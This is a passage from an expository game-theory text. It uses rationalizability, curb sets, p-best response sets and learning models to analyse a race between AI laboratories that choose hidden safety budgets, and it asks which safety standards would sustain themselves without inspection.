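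If each firm knows that the other is rational, it can rule out rival speeds below 0.090 or above 0.414. The best replies to these two speeds, 0.224 and 0.351, become the new limits, and the firms can repeat the argument.

| Rounds of deletion | Lowest speed left | Highest speed left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.324 | 0.334 |

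Both limits tend to 1/3, the equilibrium speed, and no other speed survives every round. The firms never reach exactly 1/3 in a finite number of rounds, but Bernheim proves that in games of this kind a player who checks enough levels of reasoning gets as close as desired to a rationalizable choice. He doubts that people will check enough levels in practice, though in this game four levels are enough to come within 0.01 of 1/3.

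An inspector who told each firm the other's speed would not change this prediction, because each firm would already have worked it out. The firms don't slow down together because each gains by being slightly faster than the other, and that gain remains when budgets are visible. Verification would have some effect if it let one firm commit first. If A could fix its speed in public before B chose, A would choose about 0.28, B would reply with 0.32, and the probability of disaster would fall from 33% to 30%.

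In the three-level example, no choice can be ruled out. The following chain of beliefs supports A's choice of None:

- A chooses None because it expects B to choose None.
- It expects this because it thinks B expects A to choose Some, and None is B's best reply to Some.
- It thinks B expects Some because it thinks B believes that A expects B to choose Some, and A's best reply to Some is to match it.
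- It thinks B attributes this expectation to A because B would choose Some if it expected A to choose None, which is where the chain began.

The chain can now repeat for ever, passing through None and Some for both firms, so either firm can rationally choose either level. A firm can also rationally choose Full if it believes that its rival will choose Full because the rival expects the same. Rational firms can therefore end up at any of the nine combinations of choices, including A at Full and B at None, where A gets 0. An inspector would be far more useful here than in the contest, because a firm cannot infer anything about its rival's level from rationality alone.

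Bernheim has a similar example, in which two players each have two strategies, and these four strategies support one another in a cycle. The game's only Nash equilibrium uses none of them and gives each player a payoff of 3. If both players use only the strategies in the cycle and are equally likely to outguess each other, each has an expected payoff of 3.5, so both would prefer that neither used the equilibrium strategy.

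### The missing minimum

The prediction of 1/3 in the contest depends on the minimum speed. Without a minimum, the equilibrium is still 1/3, but every speed above 0 and up to 1/3 is rationalizable. For example, a firm may choose 0.2 because it expects its rival to choose 0.067. The rival would choose 0.067 if it expected the firm to choose 0.005, and the firm would choose 0.005 if it expected the rival to choose about 0.00003. Each step requires a lower speed than the last, so the chain can continue indefinitely only if there is no minimum.

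With the minimum at 0.01, this chain breaks when it reaches 0.005. A minimum of one millionth of the budget would break it two steps later. A modeller might add such a minimum only to keep the formula well-behaved, and nobody expects a firm to choose a speed near it, yet it reduces a wide range of predictions to a single one.

### What the firms must believe

*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) and *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* (Tan and Werlang, 1988) connect the rounds of deletion to what players believe about each other. In a finite game with two firms, the rationalizable choices are exactly those a firm can make if both firms are rational and their rationality is common belief. Later work calls this condition "rationality and common belief in rationality".

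One half of the result can be shown round by round. A rational firm's choice survives the first round of elimination. If the firm also believes that its rival is rational, its choice survives the second, because its conjecture includes only choices that a rational rival could make. Each further level of belief adds a round, and Tan and Werlang show that the levels and rounds match exactly.

For the other half, we need to find suitable beliefs for every choice that survives. The chain in the three-level example shows how. Suppose there are four possible firms: an A and a B that choose None, and an A and a B that choose Some. Each is certain which of the others it faces, as in the chain, and makes a best reply. Every firm in this group is therefore rational and certain that its rival is also in the group, so their rationality is common belief.

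The beliefs in this construction need not be true. The A that chooses None is certain that B will choose None too, but it may face the B that chooses Some. Then B correctly expects A to choose None and gets 3, while A is wrong about B and gets 1. Both are rational, and each correctly believes that the other is rational.

These premises can therefore hold even when budgets are hidden. Unlike Aumann and Brandenburger's premises, they do not require a firm to know its rival's conjectures. The basic result assumes that both firms know the payoffs, although Bernheim regards this assumption as inessential.

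Brandenburger and Dekel also show that rationalizable choices allow the same set of expected payoffs as a kind of equilibrium in which a mediator privately recommends a choice to each firm. The firms may disagree about how the mediator selects recommendations, but each finds it best to follow any recommendation it receives, even one it had thought impossible. The usual notion of correlated equilibrium also requires the firms to share one prior, so that they agree about how the mediator selects recommendations.

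### Dominance, and a third firm

A strictly dominated choice is never a best reply, so the first round removes it. In finite games with two firms, a choice that is never a best reply is also strictly dominated, if mixtures count as alternatives. Suppose A in the three-level example could also buy a token safety programme that gives it a payoff of 1.5 whatever B does. No single level dominates the programme, because it does better than None if B chooses Some, and better than Some or Full if B chooses None. But an even mixture of None and Some gives A 2 whatever B does, so it strictly dominates the programme. Whatever A's conjecture about B, at least one of None and Some gives an expected payoff of at least 2, so the programme is never a best reply.

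Pearce proves the general result by starting with a choice *s*₀ that is never a best reply and imagining a game in which the firm tries to maximize its gain over *s*₀ while an opponent picks the rival's action to minimize it. This game has an equilibrium, perhaps in mixed strategies. The firm's equilibrium gain must be positive because *s*₀ is not a best reply to the opponent's strategy. Because the opponent is already minimizing the gain, the firm's equilibrium strategy gains at least as much against every other action, so it strictly dominates *s*₀. For two firms, iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies therefore leaves exactly the rationalizable ones.

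With three firms, which choices are rationalizable depends on whether a firm may believe that its rivals' choices are correlated. Bernheim does not allow such beliefs. An example from Brandenburger and Dekel, adapted here to a race, shows the difference this can make. A and B each decide whether to keep or cut their safety budgets, and C chooses among three plans. A cautious plan earns C 1 if A keeps its budget, an aggressive plan earns it 1 if A cuts, and an industry plan earns it 0.7 if A and B do the same thing. Each plan earns nothing otherwise.

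If C thinks that A and B will either both keep or both cut their budgets, with equal probability, the industry plan is worth 0.7 and each of the others 0.5. But if C has to treat its rivals' choices as independent, the industry plan is never a best reply. The probability that A and B match is then at most the probability of A's more likely action. The plan suited to that action is worth that probability, and the industry plan is worth at most 0.7 times as much.

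If C adopts the industry plan, A and B each earn 2 when they make the same choice and 0 when they differ. Under either of C's other plans, each earns 1 for keeping its budget and 0 for cutting it. If C must treat A's and B's choices as independent, A and B can rule out the industry plan, so both keep their budgets and C adopts the cautious plan. If C can believe their choices are correlated, every choice by every firm is rationalizable.

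Bernheim excludes correlation because players who choose separately cannot affect each other's choices, though he would allow it if they had communicated beforehand. Brandenburger and Dekel think independence suits players in separate rooms in a laboratory experiment, and correlation suits players who can all respond to outside events that the model leaves out. AI companies can all respond to such events, so the version with correlated conjectures suits them better, and iterated deletion gives the right answer for any number of firms.

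### Races with strategic complements

Choices are strategic complements if a firm wants to do more of something when its rival does more of it. The standard formal condition is that a player's marginal gain from raising its own strategy grows as its rival raises its strategy (Chen and Gazzale, 2004). In the contest, a firm's best reply always rises with its rival's speed, but the formal condition fails for a very slow firm facing a very fast one. The condition holds for all speeds that remain after two rounds of deletion.

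Milgrom and Roberts (1990) prove in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that, in games that meet the condition, the pure Nash equilibria and the rationalizable strategies have the same upper and lower bounds. The contest table shows why. If both firms start at the highest possible speed and repeatedly make best replies, they slow down until they reach a speed that is a best reply to itself, which is an equilibrium. No rationalizable speed can be higher. Starting from the lowest possible speed gives the lower bound in the same way, and if there is only one equilibrium, the two bounds are equal.

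Suppose instead that a race has equilibria at speeds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. No speed below 0.2 or above 0.8 is rationalizable. If best replies change gradually, every speed in between is rationalizable, because a firm may think that its rival is aiming for a different equilibrium. A modeller can therefore find the range from the slowest and fastest equilibria alone. Milgrom and Roberts also show that these bounds move in a consistent direction as certain features of the game change, so a fine that made extra speed less profitable against every rival would not raise either bound.

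They list arms races, competition in research and development, and the adoption of new technology among the applications. But a race need not have this structure. Bernheim's main example is an industry in which firms choose how much to produce, and each wants to produce less when the others produce more. Suppose a firm's best output is half the difference between 12 and its rivals' total output. A firm alone in the market would produce 6. If it has one rival, which will produce at most 6, it should produce at least 3. The rival, expecting at least 3, then produces at most 4.5, and repeating this reasoning narrows the range until both produce 4.

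With two rivals, deletion stops at once and leaves every output from 0 to 6 rationalizable, although the only equilibrium is 3 each. The rivals might produce 6 each, in which case the firm should produce nothing, or they might produce nothing, in which case it should produce 6. Adding a third firm to the contest does not have this effect, and deletion still leaves only the equilibrium speed of 0.4. A race in which firms slowed down as their rivals sped up could well behave like Bernheim's industry, so it matters whether best replies slope up or down.

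### When deletion leaves nothing, or takes more than for ever

Bernheim proves that at least one choice survives every round of elimination if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. Each round then leaves a nonempty closed set inside the previous one, and nested sets of this kind within a compact set always have at least one member in common. Rationalizable pure choices exist even without the convex strategy sets and single-peaked payoffs that are also required to guarantee a pure equilibrium, because the firms' choices do not have to be best responses to each other.

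If the strategy sets are not compact, deletion can eliminate every strategy. Suppose each firm names a whole number as its speed, with no upper limit. The firm with the higher number gets 1 and the other gets 0, and in a tie both get 0. Naming 0 never wins, so it is never a best reply. Once both firms have ruled out 0, naming 1 never wins either. Every number is eventually deleted in this way, so two rational firms cannot have common belief in each other's rationality in this game. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) gives an example of this kind.

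An artificial extension needs even more rounds of elimination. Besides racing, a firm can now copy its rival, which gives a payoff of 1 if the rival races and 0 otherwise, or stay out, which gives 1 if the rival does not race and 0 otherwise. Racing gives 0 against a rival that copies or stays out. The numbers again disappear one at a time, so some remain after any finite number of rounds, and a firm can still justify copying. Copying loses its justification only after infinitely many rounds have removed all the numbers. One more round then removes copying, and only staying out remains.

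In *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, Apt (2007) credits Barton Lipman with discovering such a game in 1994. Apt proves that in every game, common belief in rationality yields the choices that survive deletion, as long as the process can continue past infinity in this way. The theorem covers notions of rationality under which a choice justified by a small set of possible rival actions stays justified when the set grows.

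Apt also distinguishes two versions of the procedure. Bernheim compares a choice with all the firm's original alternatives, while Pearce compares it only with those not yet eliminated. For strict dominance, Apt attributes the second version to Martin Dufwenberg and Mark Stegeman. The versions agree if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, but otherwise the second can be misleading. Suppose a firm's payoff is its speed, which can be any number below 1. Every speed is worse than some higher one. If a modeller removes every speed except 0.5, the second version keeps 0.5 because no better speed is left, even though the firm would prefer 0.6.

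Races in which the faster firm always wins have compact strategy sets but discontinuous payoffs. Earlier results connecting rationalizability to probabilistic beliefs about beliefs assumed continuity. Zoble extends the connection to payoffs that are pointwise limits of sequences of continuous functions, which include payoffs that jump at a tie. For these payoffs, common belief in rationality supports every rationalizable strategy, though the theorem does not guarantee that one exists. For much more irregular payoffs, whether the connection holds depends on the axioms of set theory. Under the continuum hypothesis, Zoble constructs a game with a rationalizable strategy that common belief in rationality does not support.

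In the winner-take-all version of the contest, every speed is rationalizable, although in the only equilibrium both firms go at full speed. A firm that is certain its rival will go at full speed gets 0 whatever it does, so every speed is a best reply. Full speed is also a best reply to full speed, so the firm's belief is consistent with its rival being rational. This reasoning depends on certainty, because a firm with any doubt about its rival would have a reason to prefer some speeds to others. Bernheim suggests a refinement that excludes such certainty, and Pearce considers a stronger concept for players who are "cautious" as well as rational.

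### Does the concept predict too little?

Bernheim calls multiplicity "a rather severe problem". He shows that when best replies change smoothly, there is a continuum of rationalizable choices unless the equilibrium is unique and stable, and he considers these requirements very demanding. In the three-level example, each firm has only three choices of safety spending (none, some or full), and rationalizability excludes none of them. A regulator therefore cannot use it to narrow down how much A will spend on safety.

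The reply is that somebody who knows only the payoffs and that the firms are rational cannot say more. Any narrower prediction needs a further assumption about what the firms expect, and Bernheim regards equilibrium as one such assumption about psychology. He uses Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without an arranged place. Two New Yorkers go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a New Yorker meeting a tourist has no obvious place to go. Laboratories in different countries, or with different views of the danger, may be just as unsure which outcome the other finds obvious.

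This reply is convincing for hidden investments, but it does not justify stopping at rationalizability, which does not distinguish far-fetched conjectures from sensible ones. Bernheim concedes that the extreme outputs in his industry example rest on extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures. In the three-level example, if we had evidence that A's managers think B is 60% likely to choose Full, we could predict that A will choose Full too, because its expected payoff would be 3 from Full and at most 2.4 from any other level. Such evidence has to come from outside the game, for example from interviews or internal documents.

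### When firms doubt each other's rationality

Common belief in rationality is a strong assumption. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2024) studies what happens when it fails. In its example, three players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average of the others' numbers. All three choose 1 if rationality is common belief, but two adults playing with a child they consider irrational can justify any number from 1 to 5.

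If the child is rational and knows that the adults underestimate it, it can justify any choice from 1 to 3. If it wrongly believes that they consider it rational, it chooses 1, while the adults may still choose up to 5. It reasons correctly from that belief and makes a more exact prediction, but the prediction may be wrong. A laboratory that assumes its rivals take its rationality for granted could make the same mistake.

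How much these doubts matter depends on the game. In the contest, a firm with no confidence in its rival's rationality can still rule out speeds below 0.090 and above 0.414 for itself, even though its rival might choose any speed up to 1. If each firm is at least 90% sure that its rival is rational and reasons with the same confidence, and thinks the rival might otherwise do anything, the firms can justify speeds from about 0.29 to 0.34, still close to 1/3. In the three-level example, such doubts cannot widen the prediction because it already includes every choice.

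## Best-reply closed sets: ranges of conduct that sustain themselves

Common belief in rationality is compatible with all nine combinations of choices in the three-level example. But suppose each firm is certain that the other will not choose Full. Full would then yield a payoff of 0, while None and Some would each yield at least 1, so neither firm chooses Full. Neither knows which of the two lower levels its rival will pick, but each correctly believes that the rival will stay within that range, and this belief gives it a reason to do the same.

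Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, call such a range a curb set, from the first letters of "closed under rational behavior". To define it for two firms, take a set *X* of choices for A and a set *Y* for B, both nonempty and compact. Let β(*Y*) be the set of all A's choices that are a best reply to at least one conjecture confined to *Y*, and let β(*X*) be the same for B. The pair is a curb set if

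β(*Y*) ⊆ *X* and β(*X*) ⊆ *Y*,

where ⊆ means "lies inside". A firm that expects its rival to stay in a curb set has no best reply outside it.

The set of all choices in a game is a curb set, since a firm has nothing outside it to choose. Smaller curb sets are therefore more interesting. A curb set is minimal if it contains no smaller curb set. A curb set is tight if it contains only best replies, so that both sides of each condition above are equal.

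In the contest example with the minimum speed of 0.01, the best replies to speeds between 0.30 and 0.35 all lie between 0.324 and 0.337. The range from 0.30 to 0.35 is therefore a curb set, but it isn't tight, because 0.30 is not a best reply to any conjecture confined to that range. It also isn't minimal, because the only minimal curb set consists of the equilibrium speed of 1/3 for both firms.

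### Agreements that hold without inspectors

Basu and Weibull suggest that players who talk before a game could agree on a set of choices for each player rather than a single choice. An agreement on a curb set needs no enforcement if each firm expects the other to keep to it. This makes closure a useful test for safety standards in a race with hidden investments, because standards often prescribe a range, such as anything above a minimum, and let the firm choose within it.

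Suppose the firms in the three-level example agree that each will make at least some safety investment. If B expects A to choose Some, B's best reply is None, which breaks the agreement. An agreement that both choose Full sustains itself, because Full is each firm's only best reply to Full. An agreement that neither chooses Full also sustains itself, but it is not a plausible safety standard. The moderate standard fails and the full one holds because B gains from differing from A only when A chooses less than Full.

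In the contest, the norm that caps speed at 0.1 fails this test, because each firm would secretly exceed it. A cap at 1/3 passes but has no effect, because both firms would choose 1/3 anyway. No range that excludes 1/3 can pass, because every curb set contains an equilibrium.

### The closed sets of the three-level example

One way to find the curb sets is to start with a single choice and add best replies until no new ones appear. If A chooses Full, B's best reply is Full, and A's best reply to that is Full again, so the search stops with Full for both firms. If A chooses None, B's best reply is Some, A's best reply to Some is Some, and B's best reply to that is None. The set now contains None and Some for each firm. Full yields a payoff of 0 against both, so the search stops here too.

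If a curb set contains both Full and a lower level for the same firm, it also contains everything else, so the whole game is the only other curb set. All three curb sets are tight.

| Curb set | Minimal? | Equilibria inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Full for both | Yes | (Full, Full) |
| None or Some for both | Yes | Even mixture of None and Some |
| All three levels for both | No | Both of the above, and the mixture of all three levels |

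The third equilibrium, in which each firm chooses None and Some with probability 0.3 each and Full with probability 0.4, lies in neither minimal set. A firm that expects its rival to choose with these probabilities is indifferent between all three levels. A slight change in that expectation makes the firm prefer one of them, and it then has no incentive to return to the original probabilities.

### Why a minimal set exists and contains an equilibrium

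Every finite game has a minimal curb set. We can start with all the choices and keep moving to a smaller curb set while one exists, and this has to end because there are only finitely many choices to remove.

When there are infinitely many choices, the process might never end. Basu and Weibull therefore assume compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. They take a chain of nested curb sets that cannot be extended, and keep only the choices that belong to every set in the chain. Compactness guarantees that such choices exist. A conjecture confined to these choices is also confined to every set in the chain, so its best replies belong to every set as well. The shared choices thus form a curb set, which is minimal because any smaller curb set inside it would extend the chain.

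Without compactness, a game may have no minimal closed set. The race in which each firm names a whole number, with no upper limit, has none. If each firm expects its rival to name at least ten, every best reply is above ten, so "ten or more" is closed. "Eleven or more" is closed in the same way, as is "twelve or more" and so on, and no number belongs to all of these sets.

A curb set contains an equilibrium. If a regulator forbade firms to choose anything outside the set, the restricted game would have an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, by Glicksberg's theorem. If the regulator then lifted the ban, neither firm would gain by changing its choice, because all its best replies were already available. The firms would therefore be in equilibrium in the original game too. The simplest curb set is a strict equilibrium, which has one choice per firm because each firm's choice is its only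 best reply to the other's.

Minimal curb sets are always tight. If one contained choices that were not best replies to any conjecture within it, we could delete them. The firms would then have fewer possible conjectures and no new best replies, so the remaining choices would still form a closed set, and the original set would not have been minimal.

### Between Nash equilibrium and rationalizability

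The largest tight curb set consists of all the rationalizable choices, at least in games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. Basu and Weibull therefore describe minimal curb sets and the rationalizable set as two ends of a spectrum. The two coincide at 1/3 in the contest but differ in the three-level example, where it is rationalizable for A to choose Full while B chooses None, though no minimal curb set allows that outcome.

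A minimal curb set can leave out a Nash equilibrium, as the three-level example shows, and it can also include choices that no equilibrium uses. Basu and Weibull give a game with one equilibrium, in which the first player randomises between two of her three strategies and the second player chooses "left" with probability 1/4. The equilibrium excludes her third strategy, but that strategy is her only best reply if she thinks left is more than 1/3 likely, and the game's only curb set contains every strategy of both players.

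The gap between 1/4 and 1/3 is small compared with any plausible error in guessing a rival's hidden budget. A firm that trusts the equilibrium probabilities only roughly may well choose the strategy that the equilibrium rules out. Curb sets allow for such errors because they include the best replies to every conjecture within the set.

### How much doubt a closed set can bear

So far we have assumed that each firm is certain its rival will stay in the set, but when investments are hidden it will have some doubt. In the three-level example, the 50% and 40% thresholds from the discussion of focal points show how much doubt it can have. The 50% threshold applies in the case least favourable to Full, where the firm expects a rival who does not choose Full to choose one particular lower level. Full is therefore the firm's only best reply whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to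 choose Full, however it divides the remaining probability between the two lower levels.

The 40% figure applies in the case most favorable to Full, where the firm thinks None and Some are equally likely. A firm that gives None and Some a combined probability above 0.6 will therefore never choose Full.

Tercieux (2006), in *p-Best response set*, turned this idea into a solution concept. A set of choices is a *p*-best response set if it contains every best reply to every conjecture that gives the set a probability of at least *p*. When *p* is 1, this is a curb set. A lower *p* is more demanding because the set must contain the best replies to more conjectures.

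| Value of *p* | Minimal *p*-best response sets in the three-level example |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Full for both; None or Some for both |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | Full for both |
| 0.5 or below | All three levels for both |

Full can therefore withstand more doubt than the lower levels. If each firm is 55% confident that its rival will choose Full, both will choose it, whereas if each is 55% confident that its rival will choose None or Some, either might still choose Full. This modestly favours Full as a prediction, but the advantage depends on invented payoffs. A firm also has to be more than 50% confident about an investment it cannot see.

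*Characterizing robust solutions in monotone games* (Barthel, Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2021) lists several properties that Tercieux proved. For every *p*, a game has at least one minimal *p*-best response set, and two different minimal sets never share a choice. A set with one choice per player is a minimal *p*-best response set exactly when those choices form a strict *p*-dominant equilibrium, in which each player's choice is their only best reply whenever they assign a probability of at least *p* to the others' equilibrium choices.

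For two-player games, Barthel and colleagues report several results under which a *p*-dominant equilibrium with *p* at or below 1/2 is strongly robust, for example to small departures from complete information about payoffs. (Full, Full) just meets this condition, because Full can tie with None or Some when the rival plays Full with probability 0.5. If the payoff of 3 in the table were 3.1, its threshold would rise to about 0.51. *p-best response set and the robustness of equilibria to incomplete information* (2006) uses *p*-best response sets to give another sufficient condition for this kind of robustness.

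In the contest, by contrast, even a little doubt changes the best reply. A firm that is 90% sure its rival will choose 1/3 should choose 0.338 if it assigns the other 10% to full speed, and about 0.302 if it assigns it to the minimum speed. A speed of 1/3 alone is therefore not a *p*-best response set for any *p* below 1, but a narrow range around it is. For *p* = 0.9, the smallest such range runs from about 0.29 to 0.34.

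There are infinitely many possible conjectures, but Barthel and colleagues prove that checking two kinds is enough in games with strategic complements. One kind gives probability *p* to the lowest choices in the set and the remaining probability to the lowest choices in the game. The other does the same with the highest choices. This shortcut also works for the range in the contest, although the contest does not have strategic complements at every speed.

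### Beliefs about beliefs

A firm may expect its rival to stay in a set because of what it thinks the rival expects. *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets* (Asheim, Voorneveld and Weibull, 2016) models this with types. A firm's type is a probability distribution over its rival's choices and types, so it covers both what the firm expects the rival to do and what it thinks the rival believes. For example, one type of A might give probability 0.8 to a B that chooses Full because it expects Full, and 0.2 to a B that chooses None because it expects Some. The model contains a type for every such distribution, so it does not exclude any belief in advance.

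For two firms in a finite game, a set *X* of choices is epistemically robust if there is some threshold below 1 such that, for every *p* from the threshold up to 1, each firm has a set of types that together satisfy two conditions:

- The choices in *X* are exactly the best replies of these types.
- The set of types includes every type that gives a probability of at least *p* to the rival's being one of the rival's types in the set and making a best reply.

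The second condition prevents the modeller from picking convenient beliefs. The modeller has to include every belief a firm could reasonably hold, given that its rival probably belongs to the chosen types.

For example, Full for both firms meets both conditions at a threshold of 0.51. The selected types for each firm are all those whose only best reply is Full, so the first condition holds by construction. Any type of A that is at least 51% confident that B both belongs to the selected types and makes a best reply must assign a probability of at least 0.51 to B choosing Full. Its only best reply is therefore Full, which means it is already a selected type, so the second condition also holds.

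The combination of None for A and Some for B fails the same test, whichever types are selected. B's selected types would all have Some as their only best reply. A type of A that is certain it faces one of these types, and certain that B will play a best reply, expects Some. By the second condition, this type must be among A's selected types, but its best reply is Some, not None.

Asheim and colleagues prove five propositions that connect robustness to curb sets. The first is that a set fails to be robust exactly when, whatever set of types is used to support it, some player has a best reply outside it. The second is that every robust set is a curb set. A curb set need not be robust, because it may contain choices that are never best replies, such as strictly dominated ones. But every curb set contains a robust set, and they identify the largest one.

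The third proposition characterises tight curb sets. It replaces the second condition with a stricter one, under which the selected types are exactly those with enough confidence in the rival. The set of all rationalizable choices is the largest tight curb set, so the proposition gives that set a new justification, which does not explicitly assume that rationality is common belief. A firm only has to assign a high enough probability to its rival being rational and belonging to the selected types.

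The last two propositions use a procedure that builds a set from beliefs. It starts with one type for each firm and adds every type that is certain that its rival is one of the types already included and makes a best reply. This step is repeated without end, and the set consists of the best replies of all the types included. By the fourth proposition, this set is the smallest curb set containing the best replies of the original types, and it is robust. By the fifth, a set is a minimal curb set if one starting pair of types generates it and no pair generates a smaller set inside it. *Epistemically stable strategy sets* (Asheim, Voorneveld and Weibull, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, has a simpler formulation, in which a set is minimal if the procedure returns it from every starting pair of types that are certain of some combination within it.

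In the three-level example, if each firm starts out certain that the other will choose Full, the procedure generates only Full. If each is certain that the other will choose None, it generates None and Some for both firms. If both start with the conjecture from the third equilibrium, every level is a best reply from the outset, so the procedure returns the whole game.

These conditions are easier for firms to meet than Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for Nash equilibrium. B only has to be confident that A's conjecture falls within a certain range, without knowing the conjecture itself, and may have some doubt about A's rationality. Such confidence is still hard to get. Asheim and colleagues don't recommend any particular solution concept, and they note that players need not avoid the strategies in a set just because the set is not robust.

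With three or more firms, it also matters whether a firm may think that its rivals' choices are correlated. Basu and Weibull exclude such conjectures, whereas Asheim and colleagues allow them, and allowing them makes closure harder to achieve. Klimm and Weibull (2009), in *Finding all minimal CURB sets*, call the stricter version "strongly closed". The two versions can lead to different minimal sets, but they agree in the earlier example, where firm C has a cautious, an aggressive and an industry plan. Correlated conjectures made every choice rationalizable there, but under both versions the only minimal curb set has A and B keeping their safety budgets and C choosing the cautious plan.

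### How repeated play could lead firms there

Firms might also end up in a curb set by learning from experience. In *Learning by Forgetful Players*, Hurkens (1994) studies a finite game that is played repeatedly. Each role has its own pool of people, one of whom plays in each period. Players have some information about the choices made in the last *K* periods but none about earlier ones. Each player forms a conjecture in which the others make only choices they made recently, and plays a best reply to it. People weigh the evidence differently, so every best reply to every such conjecture has some chance of occurring.

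Hurkens proves that if the memory length *K* is large enough, play settles in a minimal curb set with probability 1. A long memory gives players many different choices to form conjectures about, so eventually they will happen to choose only from one minimal curb set for *K* periods in a row. By then they have forgotten all other choices, so their conjectures, and therefore their best replies, stay within the set. Play may keep changing within the set forever.

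In the three-level example, once both roles have chosen Full for *K* successive periods, they choose Full from then on. But if the race begins with several periods at None and Some, nobody will ever choose Full, even though both firms would prefer (Full, Full). Players who look only at what others have done recently have no reason to consider Full.

The result still holds if some players imitate others instead of making best replies, or if some are sophisticated enough to anticipate what others will do. Other changes lead to related concepts. With some kinds of uncertainty, for example, play can settle in sets larger or smaller than the minimal curb sets. Peyton Young similarly found that play ends in a minimal curb set in almost all finite games when players remember only a limited past, see a random sample of it and expect others to act with the frequencies in that sample. The exceptions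 are games with coincidental ties between payoffs.

Players who sometimes make mistakes can leave a minimal set, and this may favour one set over another. *Adaptive learning and p-best response sets* (Durieu, Solal and Tercieux, 2011) shows that if mistakes are rare and *p* is low enough, only choices in the unique minimal *p*-best response set can persist in the long run. The theorem could single out Full in the three-level example only if its explicit upper limit on *p* were above 0.5, because when *p* is 0.5 or lower, the only minimal *p*-best response set is the whole game.

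Mistakes favour Full, because fewer are needed to lead a firm to it than away from it. A firm has no reason to abandon Full until mistakes make up at least half of what it observes. If its rival otherwise splits its choices evenly between None and Some, the firm has a reason to try Full once mistaken choices of Full make up 40% of what it observes. But when mistakes are rare, it could take a very long time for enough of them to coincide, and a race to build a dangerous technology may end first.

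All these processes require players to learn what others chose. Firms that learn only who won, not how much the winner spent on safety, cannot form conjectures this way. Hurkens identifies two classes of games in which players need to observe only the outcomes of past play, but a race might not belong to either. The theory fits better where budgets become known after a year or two, through departing staff or court cases.

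Another argument for curb sets does not depend on any particular learning process. Asheim and colleagues cite Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull's result that every curb set contains a strategically stable set, a collection of equilibria that survives small mistakes by the players. This is reassuring, though it does not show that firms will reach those equilibria.

### Finding the sets by computer

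The method used by hand in the three-level example also works for much larger games. *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* (Benisch, Davis and Sandholm, 2010) automates it for two players. The algorithm starts with one choice for one player, the seed, and then takes the players in turn. For each choice a player could make, it checks whether any conjecture confined to the rival's current set would make that choice a best reply. The conjecture's probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the choice's expected payoff must be at least as high as that of every alternative. These conditions are all linear, so a computer can quickly determine whether any probabilities satisfy them.

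If such a conjecture exists, the algorithm adds the choice to the set. It stops when there is nothing left to add for either player, and the result is the smallest curb set that contains the seed. Repeating this with each possible seed, and discarding any set that contains a smaller one, yields all the minimal curb sets. The running time grows polynomially with the number of strategies. No polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. With three players, the problem becomes harder if conjectures must treat the others' choices as independent, because the conditions then involve products of probabilities.

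Benisch and colleagues also prove that two different minimal curb sets never overlap. If they shared one of A's choices, B's best replies to it would lie in both, and the choices common to the two sets would form a smaller curb set. An outsider who knew that two firms were in some minimal set could therefore identify the set from one firm's choice. In the three-level example, if A had chosen Some, the outsider could infer that B had chosen None or Some.

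They tested the algorithms on many kinds of computer-generated games. The smallest curb set was usually either a single choice for each player or the whole game. Most games with randomly drawn payoffs had a very small curb set, but games in which one player's gain tended to be the other's loss almost never did. Races that one firm wins and the other loses resemble games of the latter kind, so curb sets may exclude little in such races. The comparison is loose, however, because the generated payoffs lack the regular structure of the contest, where the minimal set is a single speed.

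### Sets that exclude too little

When the only curb set is the whole game, the concept predicts nothing. Sometimes this happens because best replies form a cycle, as in the three-level example without Full. Benisch and colleagues also construct games of any size in which the only equilibrium uses two strategies per player, yet the only curb set contains every strategy. Each additional strategy is a best reply to one already in the set, so none can be left out.

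At other times the cause is a tie, as in this race, which uses the payoffs from one of Basu and Weibull's examples. Firms A and B can each be careful or careless. A gets 1 unless both are careless, in which case it gets 0. B gets 1 if both are careful and 0 otherwise. If both are careful, neither can do better by switching, but A does equally well by being careless, so a curb set has to include that choice. If A is careless, B gains nothing from care, so the set must also include carelessness by B, and it then covers the whole game.

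To fix this, Basu and Weibull count only best replies that are not weakly dominated. A choice is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Carelessness is weakly dominated for both firms in this race, so careful conduct by both firms is closed under the revised definition, which they call curb\*. They describe players who behave this way as cautious as well as rational.

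Mark Voorneveld's "prep sets" must contain at least one best reply to every conjecture confined to the set, whereas curb sets must contain all of them. Careful conduct by both firms is a prep set in the race above, because being careful is one of A's best replies to a careful rival, and the set need not include A's other best reply. Prep sets are no improvement in the three-level example. A firm has only one best reply if it thinks None slightly more likely than Some, and a different one if it thinks the reverse, so the set must contain both levels.

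A smaller prep set gives a stronger prediction, but it requires a firm to expect its rival to stay inside the set even when the rival could leave without lowering its payoff. Habit can justify this expectation, because players who favour best replies that they have used recently end up in minimal prep sets. But a firm that cannot see its rival's budget also cannot see its rival's habits, and it would fail to notice such departures.

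### Which set, and why believe in it?

When a game has several minimal curb sets, it is unclear which one players will settle on, just as when a game has several equilibria. Payoffs may suggest an answer, and in the three-level example both firms do better at Full. In another of Basu and Weibull's examples, one minimal set is a strict equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1. The other is larger, with two strategies for each player, and gives payoffs between 2 and 3. Basu and Weibull think players would be more likely to agree on the larger set, even though it leaves open which strategy each will choose.

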